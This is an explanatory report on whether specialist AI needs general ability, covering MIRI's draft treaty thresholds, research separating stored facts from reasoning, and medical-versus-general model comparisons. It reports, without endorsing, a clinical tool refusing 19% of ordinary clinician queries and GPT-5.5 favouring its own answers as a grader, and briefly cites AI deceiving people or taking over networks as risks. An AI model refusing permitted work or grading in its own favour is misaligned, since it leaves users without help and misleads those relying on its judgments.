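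MIRI's later proposal is more permissive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that could destroy humanity. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would ban using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Of the remaining runs, only those above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

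Many specialist models would be too small to need an exemption. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through Mini-Enedina's data would take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. That is roughly 1/70,000 of the level at which inspectors become involved.

For larger projects, the draft treaty would let the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions to the training limits for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, subject to a veto by either country. The body could also allow runs above 10^24 operations, under supervision.

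The other exemption is for research. The draft restricts work on better methods for training general AI, but it permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as work on medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A neighbouring paragraph is looser, leaving application-specific research unrestricted as long as it does not advance those capabilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence). A method that made a medical model somewhat better at general reasoning might be allowed under the looser wording but not the stricter one.

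MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the permitted uses as "narrow applications", but a general model can have narrow applications. The rule is about whether the research advances general ability beyond what already exists, so an exempt medical model can still have general ability. A company could fine-tune an existing general model on medical data without approval, as long as this took fewer than 10^22 operations.

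This makes the argument that experts need breadth a weaker objection to the draft than it might appear. If a medical model needs a general model only as a starting point, dozens of suitable ones already exist, and Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using them. But if further progress in diagnosis requires better general reasoning, the draft restricts the research that would most improve medical AI.

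*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a stricter version of the treaty. It too can exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the limits on training, but only if two-thirds of an executive council agree. Its article on research has no exemption for particular applications. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models that would make them more capable or efficient, even if a hospital invented it.

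### Three ways to decide what counts as narrow

These proposals rely on different tests, and a system can pass one while failing another.

One advantage of a test based on training data is that inspectors can apply it before training starts. Scher and colleagues already provide for inspectors to examine the data and code for larger runs. AlphaFold passes because it learned from molecular structures, and Mini-Enedina passes because its examples came from a solver. But the test would exclude any specialist that needs ordinary language, even one with a harmless use. It also does little to detect danger within the field, since a model trained only on biological data could conceivably help someone design a pathogen. And it could miss general ability that enters indirectly, for example through medical case histories that a general model wrote.

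A test of observed abilities, like Yudkowsky's condition about talking and planning, comes closer to what people are worried about, but it can't be applied until a model is at least partly trained. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use the amount of computing as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft would reduce this problem, but not remove it, by letting the technical body examine partly trained models and pause a run if it found something worrying. An examiner also has to look for the right abilities. AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, but only in Go, so a ban on all planning would cover it even though almost nobody considers it dangerous.

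A test based on application is the easiest to write into law but the least informative about the model. "Medical diagnosis" could describe a program that reads heart tracings or a general model offered under a hospital's brand. "Scientific discovery" is even broader and could cover both GraphCast and a system that reads papers in every field, forms hypotheses and plans experiments.

Even AlphaFold is narrow only under some definitions. After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, governments convened an international panel of experts, which reported in 2025 on the risks of general-purpose AI. The panel counted a model as general-purpose if it could perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology, and gave AlphaFold 3 as an example. It also held that a general-purpose model remains one after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks,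 which implies that the model would keep that classification however much ability it lost.

The panel uses "general" differently from this report, which calls a model general if it was trained on broad data. Both definitions are reasonable for their purposes. Someone worried about misuse in biology has reason to care how many things a biological model can do, but a person worried that a system could deceive people or take over a computer network would care more about language, planning and knowledge of the human world, which AlphaFold 3 lacks. A rule that exempted "narrow AI" without defining it would leave the choice of definition to whoever interprets the rule.

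### What people still do

The most serious objection to the case for narrow expertise is that its best examples are all tasks people had already turned into well-defined problems. A biologist decides which protein is worth studying, gives AlphaFold the sequence, and judges whether a drug that binds to the protein is likely to help anyone. A forecaster explains what the predicted winds mean for a particular town, and an official decides whether to evacuate it. MYCIN relied on its users in the same way. In the diabetes case, a narrow model might predict the patient's blood sugar very well and still never mention eyesight.

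AlphaFold and GraphCast have a great deal of domain expertise if the term means reliable competence at particular tasks, but no system described here has it if the term means everything a structural biologist or a meteorologist does. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to permit, but it supports a more modest conclusion, that narrow AI can do some of an expert's tasks and people with general ability have to do the rest.

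The boundary between the two can move. Predicting the weather once required a physical simulation and a lot of human judgement, but researchers have turned much of it into a problem that a network can learn from past records. They could do the same for parts of medicine that start from a standard input, such as a scan or a heart tracing. Doing so for a conversation with a patient seems much harder, because part of the skill is working out which facts belong in the input.

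Aguirre accepts this division of labour and regards it as an advantage. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he writes, because the world already has nuclear physicists. He would rather give scientists and doctors better tools than replace them, and he concedes that cures for diseases would therefore take longer. This position is coherent, but it has considerable drawbacks. Experts' time would still limit what narrow systems could accomplish, and people without access to an expert would benefit least.

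Developers therefore have a strong incentive to let a general model do the expert's part, and advocates of specialised systems themselves allow for this. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a general model could decide which specialist should handle each question. Drexler's list of services includes interpreting people's requests and modelling their concerns, which could hardly work without broad knowledge of human life. Aguirre envisages composite systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, although no single component is, and he would permit them if people could strictly control them.

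Each specialist in such an arrangement might pass any of the tests for narrowness. The combined system could still read a patient's letter, choose which models to run and act on the results. A rule that exempts narrow systems would therefore have to specify whether a general model may operate them.

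## The view that reasoning is needed but most facts are not

On the middle view, a specialist model needs language, common sense and a compact general reasoning ability, but its developers can leave out most other facts or keep them in a library that the model consults. For example, a general model that reads a patient's letter and decides which tools to run has to understand language and plan, but it may not need to store the order of the kings of England.

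### The cognitive core

The best-known advocate of this view is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In a June 2025 post, which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes, he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already mentioned the idea as a goal, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*

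Karpathy explained his reasons later that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks a network gains two unrelated things from learning to predict internet text, facts and the internal procedures that let it pick up a pattern and solve a problem. He wants to keep only the procedures. He suspects the facts do some harm, because models rely on them too much and then perform badly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

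He also blames memorisation for the size of today's models. A typical web page in a training set is junk, such as strings of stock symbols, and a model uses most of its capacity to compress it. He guesses that in the next couple of decades, with better data, a billion parameters might be enough for a model that reasons well and looks up the facts it lacks. He offers no experiment to support this prediction.

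Looking a fact up can help even when a model has seen it before. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its input. Goedecke argues that looking facts up would also take far less computation. A model that sorts someone's email currently has to use all its weights, including those that store the plots of television series, when it could instead be given a short search result if an email mentions a series.

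There is no ready-made dataset of reasoning without facts. In a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He therefore expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because it would take large models to rewrite the data into a form that small ones could learn from. In effect, his position is that a model needs broad knowledge to learn to reason, but does not need it to reason afterwards.

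Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters from late 2024, fits this prediction fairly well. A large share of its training data was synthetic, and its main teacher was GPT-4o, a larger model. Phi-4 scored about 80% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%, partly because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline such questions instead of guessing. Phi-4 still scored about 85% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, which suggests that it kept textbook facts while losing obscure ones.

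### Teaching a model to look facts up

Ordinary retrieval supplements a model that has already memorised a lot. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop a model from memorising specific facts.

Their example is a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. Part of what a reader needs here applies to everyone: people have mothers, who give birth to them in some place at some time. Zhao and colleagues want the model's parameters to hold that part. The date, the town and the mother's name apply to one man, so they belong in a database. The method has four steps:

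1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, writing each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769".
2. A smaller model learns from these examples, once a filter has removed the poor ones, and marks up the whole training corpus, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts go into a database of 54.6 million entries. The training text now contains a database query and its result wherever a marked fact occurs.
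3. A new model trains on this text by predicting each token in turn, but its errors on the returned values don't count. If V is the set of positions that those values occupy, training minimises L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over every position t outside V. The model gains by writing the right query and by using the answer, but gains nothing by producing the answer from memory.
4. When someone uses the model, it writes until it produces a marker that triggers a query. The database returns the value from the entry closest in meaning, and the model carries on from there.

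The researchers then asked models to write short biographies and measured what share of the claims a trusted source supported. An ordinary model with 382 million parameters scored 14.0%. A model of the same size trained with the database scored 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters. With the database switched off, its score fell to 12.8%. The two small models did about equally well on five tests of language understanding, so moving facts into the database had not noticeably harmed that ability.

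The separation was incomplete, since the model could still fill in the missing word in 38.5% of factual statements without its database, compared with 58.1% with it. The format is also restrictive. A fact like Napoleon's birth date fits into a database entry, but it is hard to see what entry would help a doctor realize that a patient with failing eyesight may be misreading a syringe. And the models were too small to test complex reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues leave as an open problem.

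### Separate storage inside the model

Another approach keeps facts in parameters but puts them in a separate part of the model. The Apple study *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) paired a small "anchor" model with a large bank of memory parameters. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. On most levels, each group has its own block of memory. Training on a document about a rare metal, for example, updates the anchor and the blocks for that topic, but not the rest of the bank. Later documents about football therefore can't overwrite what is stored in the metal's blocks.

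An anchor model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on tests that need specific knowledge, and 40.3% after further training with the memory bank, from which it fetched 18 million parameters for each question. Adding the same number of parameters without selecting them by topic gave only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from fetching the right block. The effect was largest for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that web pages mention least, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time without its memory bank and 83% with it.

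This study provides little evidence about reasoning, which the researchers left for later work. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is more informative on this question. It compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the same total size, training data and amount of computing per token. One had a standard design. The other replaced about a fifth of the standard model's parameters with a lookup table that uses each sequence of two or three tokens to retrieve stored information.

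They expected the table to reduce the network's work. An ordinary model takes several layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", identifying first a country, then a title, and only then a particular woman. A table can supply much of this in one step, which frees the later layers for other work.

The model with the table scored 3.0 points higher on MMLU and 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Its gain was larger, at 5.0 points, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This supports Karpathy's suspicion that storing facts takes up capacity that a model could use for reasoning. It doesn't show that the model could do without the facts, because they were still in the table.

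Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. The comparison is rough because the network had never trained without its table. For that reason they reported only these two kinds of test, so we don't know how much reasoning survived.

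In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning directly by removing memorised material from OLMo 2 7B, an open general model that was not designed for such removal. They estimated how sharply the model's errors would increase, averaged over a large sample of text, if they nudged its weights in various directions. A direction that many different inputs rely on has a large effect on this average, while one used only to recite a single passage has almost none. The researchers removed the directions with little average effect from three of the model's layers.

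The model had been able to complete a set of memorised training passages word for word 99.9% of the time, and the edit reduced this to 3.4%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

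The middle view predicts the results in the first three rows. The last is harder for it to explain, because mathematics is the usual example of reasoning without facts. Merullo and colleagues traced much of the damage to arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Either the original model had memorised sums like this one, or it relied on specialised machinery that few other tasks use. A calculator could make up for the lost arithmetic, but the result suggests that some of what looks like reasoning may be stored in much the same way as facts.

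Common facts also survived better than rare ones. The model's accuracy in naming countries' largest cities hardly changed, while its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The edit therefore left something like general knowledge in place, and nobody has shown that the reasoning would survive without it.

### A lean model for medical questions

Medicine is a good test of this view because so much of it seems to consist of facts. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 medical and biological tests into those that mainly require recall and those that mainly require reasoning. It put only 32.8% in the reasoning group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 56.9% on the recall questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions. Thapa and colleagues argue that a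 model can look up facts with a search engine but has to weigh competing diagnoses itself.

The division between reasoning and recall questions is less clear than these percentages suggest. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, and a rule based only on question length agreed 72% of the time. Long questions may be harder for several reasons, including that they require more facts. When Thapa and colleagues trained their own model by reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, its score on recall questions also improved.

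*Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the kind the middle view recommends. Its library held summaries of 989 pages about medical conditions from the website of Britain's National Health Service. GPT-4o generated fictional patients whose complaints matched particular pages. Some described their symptoms plainly, some exaggerated them and some played them down. For each patient, a search component found the five most similar pages. The system's language model then had to name the condition and choose between self-care, urgent primary care and a hospital emergency department.

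The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model about 20 times larger, 2,000 of the invented cases with the retrieved pages, and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then fine-tuned the smaller model to imitate these records and tested it on 1,000 other cases.

| Model | Right condition, no pages | Right condition, five pages |
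|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38% | 54% |
| Chan and colleagues' tuned version | not tested | 56% |
| s1.1-32B | not tested | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 56% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise the comparison with s1.1-32B, a general reasoner of the same size that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model. The tuned model beat it by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the kind of patient and whether the task was to name the condition or choose the next step. But the original Qwen model, given the same pages, also beat s1.1. Much of the gap may therefore come from a disadvantage of s1.1's training, which Chan and colleagues describe as mathematical, rather than a benefit of the medical tuning. Compared with retrieval alone, the tuning added only two points for conditions and one for next steps.

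Tuning mattered more for small models. A tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53%, nearly as good as DeepSeek-R1, and could run on most modern laptops. Without tuning, a model of that size made poor use of the pages it received.

The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, are the most favourable to the idea of a cognitive core. Of all the models, it did worst without the pages and best with them. But Chan and colleagues think it failed without them partly because it considered too many possibilities, so its low score does not measure only missing knowledge.

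These experiments show that a library can replace a good deal of medical knowledge, but not that a medical model can do without world knowledge, because they did not remove any. The lean model started as Qwen, a general model, then learned from a larger one, and presumably kept most of Qwen's everyday knowledge. The test also favored retrieval, because GPT-4o wrote every case from a page in the library.

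### Knowing what to look up

Even in these favourable conditions, the five pages returned by the search included the right one in only 76% of cases, so no model relying on those pages could be expected to do better than that. Fetching 30 pages would have raised the figure to 93% but given the model much more to read. Chan and colleagues also tried rewording the queries and reordering the results, but neither consistently helped.

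The problem is worse when a fact's importance isn't obvious. A search for causes of low potassium will probably turn up licorice, and the model can then ask the patient about tea. But for the diabetic patient with failing eyesight, a search for causes of high blood sugar would return pages about diet, infection and doses. A model would search for how poor eyesight affects injections only if it already suspected a connection, and then it would hardly need the search.

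Thapa and colleagues classify a similarly structured question as reasoning. A mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is wheezing and sweating, and his pupils have shrunk. These are signs of poisoning by a common type of pesticide, which he could have come into contact with through the tractor. A search on the symptoms might well succeed, but seeing why the tractor matters requires some idea of what happens on farms.

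Exceptions cause the same problem. Nothing would prompt a legal model that has learned that birds fly to check whether penguins do, so it would decide the dispute over the bird cage wrongly. Useful analogies are even harder to look up, because they may come from a field that no query would mention.

Karpathy concedes part of this. He told Patel that a model needs a basic curriculum of knowledge, because if it has to look everything up "you can't think in your head". Goedecke goes further and doubts that the most useful models will ever be strong reasoners with almost no general knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples before they can apply it generally, and he suggests that the technique may still depend on those examples. He also points to Anthropic's research on patterns of activity inside models. Given a question about dogs, a small model activates a pattern for "dog",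 while a larger one also activates patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs such abstractions, it may not fit into a small model.

The middle view is therefore most defensible when it is limited to rare facts. Zhao and colleagues and Pouransari and colleagues both deliberately keep common knowledge in the main network, and the experiment on OLMo 2 mostly left it intact. Supporters of the middle view thus largely agree with those who think experts need breadth that a model needs common sense. They disagree about the rest of its knowledge, and the evidence favours leaving a lot of that out, at least for questions whose wording points towards the answer.

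### One core, many libraries

If the middle view is right, it weakens the argument that specialist models are safe because they are narrow. A specialist would still have general reasoning, which is the ability that transfers most widely. A model that can work out from documents why a patient's potassium is low can probably do something similar with documents about a failing power station or a computer network. Its medical expertise lies largely in the documents it consults, and a user could replace them with documents on another subject.

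Pouransari and colleagues found that adding knowledge to a model after training is technically straightforward. They attached memory banks to three existing open models without changing the models' own weights. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, gave 1.7% of atomic numbers correctly without the memory banks and 49.2% with them. Training the banks on over a trillion tokens took a lot of compute, but putting documents into a model's input takes almost none.

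Knowledge tests would also be a poor way to check whether a specialist is narrow. An examiner who asked o3-mini to name conditions without giving it any pages would have concluded that it was much worse at the task than GPT-4o. A better test would give the model documents from an unfamiliar field and check how well it could use them.

Separating facts from reasoning offers one safeguard, because an operator can inspect a library of facts, record what a model looks up in it and delete dangerous entries. In the Apple study, blocking the most relevant sixteenth of the memory bank cut one model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. A developer could withhold information about pathogens in the same way. This works only while the operator controls every source the model can use, so it suits a service that a hospital runs on its own computers much better than a model that anyone can download.

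Karpathy has the second kind in mind. In his post, he envisaged cognitive cores running by default on every personal computer, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025). Training these cores might also fall below limits on computing power. At six operations per parameter per token, training a core with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. The larger model used to prepare the training data might well exceed that level, but many such models already exist.

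## Medical models compared with general models

Researchers have compared medical and general language models many times, and for years most expected the medical models to do better. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes how, after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the belief spread that a model trained on a field's own data would always outperform a general one.

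### From PubMedBERT to Medprompt

Early results supported that belief. In 2020, researchers at Microsoft trained PubMedBERT from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It beat both BERT and models that had started with BERT's general training and then continued on biomedical text. The researchers fine-tuned every model separately for each test, and the tests were small tasks, such as picking out the names of drugs and diseases in a sentence. PubMedBERT shows that a network can learn to process medical prose without general text, but it could not have given advice about a patient.

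The next medical models started from general ones. In December 2022, Google adapted its general model PaLM to medical questions, producing Med-PaLM, which scored about 67% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% within months, as *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) recounts. The review *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* attributes the better medical knowledge of specialised models like Med-PaLM 2 to their training on biomedical text. But Google had also switched to a stronger general model, so medical tuning explains only part of the improvement.

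In November 2023, Microsoft researchers got a better score, about 90%, without any medical tuning. Their method, Medprompt, changed only the input to OpenAI's GPT-4. For each exam question, the method found similar practice questions and showed GPT-4 worked answers to them. It then asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeated the question with the answer choices in different orders, and took the most common answer. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, this result showed that a general model could match or exceed medically tuned models on standard tests. GPT-4 did have some specialist help, because the worked examples came from a large bank of medical questions.

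All these comparisons mix the effect of medical training with differences between the underlying models. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reduced that problem by comparing seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model and checked whether each difference was statistically significant. When the models saw three worked examples first, the medical version won about 12% of the comparisons, lost 38% and tied the rest. The team argued that earlier reports of large gains came partly from giving both models a prompt that suited the medical one.

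### The Nature Medicine study

The most contested recent comparison comes from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and compares finished products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, and Nature Medicine published an expanded version in June 2026. The medical products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes with a subscription to a medical reference work. Both rely heavily on searching medical literature and writing an answer from what they find. The published version compared them with three general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

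Each system first answered 500 MedQA questions, then 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria based on physicians' opinions. Three language models applied the criteria and decided by majority vote. For the final stage, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT while working. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three physicians scored each answer. The researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results, because clinicians often see it.

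TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores for the first two stages. The scores for the third are in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
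| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher at every stage, though Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was three questions out of 500. On the real queries, all 12 physicians rated the general models above the clinical tools overall, and the clinical tools did about as well as Google's free summary. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, but usually by one point. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

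The clinical tools seem to have lost mainly on the completeness and clarity of their answers. Physicians could attach a note to a low score, and the researchers later sorted 101 of these notes by type of error. Physicians noted factual errors four times for OpenEvidence, twice for UpToDate, and one to three times for each general model. They complained that an answer was disorganised or hard to follow 13 times for OpenEvidence, but only four times for the three general models together. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. If a refusal earned the lowest mark, refusals alone would explain its low average, because its remaining answers would have averaged about 3.7.

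### The dispute over the study

The first version had no human raters, and one of the journal's two referees thought its flaws too serious for "incremental revision". OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model scored highest. MedQA and HealthBench are also public, so the models might have seen the questions in training. The second referee added that this favours general models, because their developers release new versions more often. The researchers had reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but had used the clinical tools by typing questions into a web page, which can add hidden instructions or cut answers short.

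In response, the researchers added the 100 real queries, which had never been public, and replaced the single grader with the panel of three. They removed a prediction that the distinction between clinical and general models might become "increasingly artificial", and agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. As for the web pages, they replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They declined to make the answers the same length and format, arguing that clinicians have to read whatever the product gives them.

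Some problems remained after these changes. The three general models being compared also served as the HealthBench grading panel. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which language models acting as judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. For MedQA, Vishwanath and colleagues tested general models from February 2026 but reused the clinical tools' answers from autumn 2025, so the tools' scores are identical in the first and final versions. This timing cannot explain the whole gap, because the first version used general models from 2025, and GPT-5 already scored 96.2%. For the real queries, the researchers collected new answers from every system in February.

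*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the companies objected much more strongly. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and an apology, alleging that the paper appeared after it refused the researchers API access for their own medical AI, which it regarded as a competing product. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone who supervised the study, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the result. The researchers had published their marking scheme and some example queries, but not all of the queries.

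Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the physicians' ratings were among its most compelling parts. But she also thought such ratings favour general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. Her point is consistent with the notes about disorganised answers, and it limits what the ratings can show about medical competence.

### A preprint that favours OpenEvidence

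Later in June 2026, a second comparison reached the opposite conclusion. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search, on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in a single week. A panel of 149 physicians, each judging questions from their own specialty, compared pairs of answers without knowing which systems had written them.

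The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources, where its margin reached 39 points. Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

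OpenEvidence helped plan this study's data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but none of the authors works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. People who answer an email from OpenEvidence may well favour it, and about half of the raters had accounts. Raters without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23 points, compared with 34 among those with accounts.

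The two studies conflict even on questions from the same benchmark, HealthBench. In the Nature Medicine study, OpenEvidence scored more than 14 points below every general model on it. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence again came first, by 14 points on accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested a version about nine months newer, collected answers through an API, and had physicians compare them directly, whereas the Nature Medicine study used language models to grade answers against criteria.

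The change of graders probably matters. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs the physicians had seen. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. Combining the three models into a jury did not help, which casts doubt on the panel in the earlier study. However, the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so language models do not always mark clinical tools down.

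Each study also took its real questions from users of one of the products it compared. NYU Langone's came from users of a version of GPT, and the preprint's came from users of OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions suits the product it came from. For example, a doctor could answer one of the sampled OpenEvidence questions, about what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, by finding the right page.

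### NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose senior authors include Rodman, offers better evidence. Its test, NOHARM, draws its cases from written requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, rather than from either kind of product. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug but wants to continue, and her next dose is two weeks away. A good answer postpones the dose and involves her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker answer that went ahead with the dose, with extra medication and a slower infusion.

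The test has 100 such cases, each with ten variants that change irrelevant details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system scores well on precision if the actions it recommends are appropriate, and on recall if it includes the actions the patient needs. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Mistakes with moderate consequences count 8 times as much as those with mild consequences, and mistakes with severe consequences count 24 times as much.

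A medical system led narrowly when the test first appeared in December 2025. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA, from the medical reference company AMBOSS, at 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%. Another clinical tool, Glass Health, was third at 59.0%, just ahead of GPT-5.

The revised version of July 2026 is more favourable to clinical tools. Wu and colleagues compared four such tools, which all search reference sources before answering, with 20 recent language models. As a group, the clinical tools outperformed the four best general models and made the fewest severe errors. Across all the systems, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases involved a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

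AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that it had placed first, and Mullie, a Doximity employee, announced the same for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (2026). Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four clinical tools, so neither company has strong grounds to claim that its tool is better than the other's.

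Part of the clinical tools' advantage seems to come from their instructions. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt asking for a complete consultation, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers think this is because the clinical tools already have carefully written instructions. But the clinical group stayed ahead under every prompt, and irrelevant changes to a case affected it less. Biased marking is unlikely to explain the lead, because general models drew up the initial list of actions and matched the answers to it, so any favouritism would presumably have helped other general models.

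NOHARM also gives some support, in the argument about web pages, to the referee who thought that the Nature Medicine study had put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. The researchers typed some of the cases into clinical products by hand, and in every available comparison the product scored lower than it had through its API. This is not conclusive, because the two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times.

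Wu and colleagues' trial with 101 physicians on the same cases tests McCarthy's assumption that a doctor will make up for what a program lacks. Physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4, but still did worse than the leading models did alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. They also thought of steps it had missed, and a plan combining both sets of recommendations would have been better than either set alone.

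### Two kinds of product

None of these studies tests an AI assistant for doctors that lacks general ability. A Nature Medicine referee pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are "LLMs at their core". The companies have not published how they built them, but both products can read a question in ordinary English and write a reasoned reply. The general models also had search tools. The medical and general systems therefore both combined a language model with search, and they differed in the model, the library searched, the instructions and the layout of the answer.

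Neither outcome, therefore, settles whether medical expertise depends on breadth. The general products may win only because their developers have more resources. A win for the clinical tools shows that a good library and careful instructions help a model that can already read and reason, but not that the model could have done without its general abilities. NOHARM's result fits the middle view's combination of a capable reasoner and a specialist library but, as in Chan and colleagues' experiment, nobody removed the reasoner's other knowledge.

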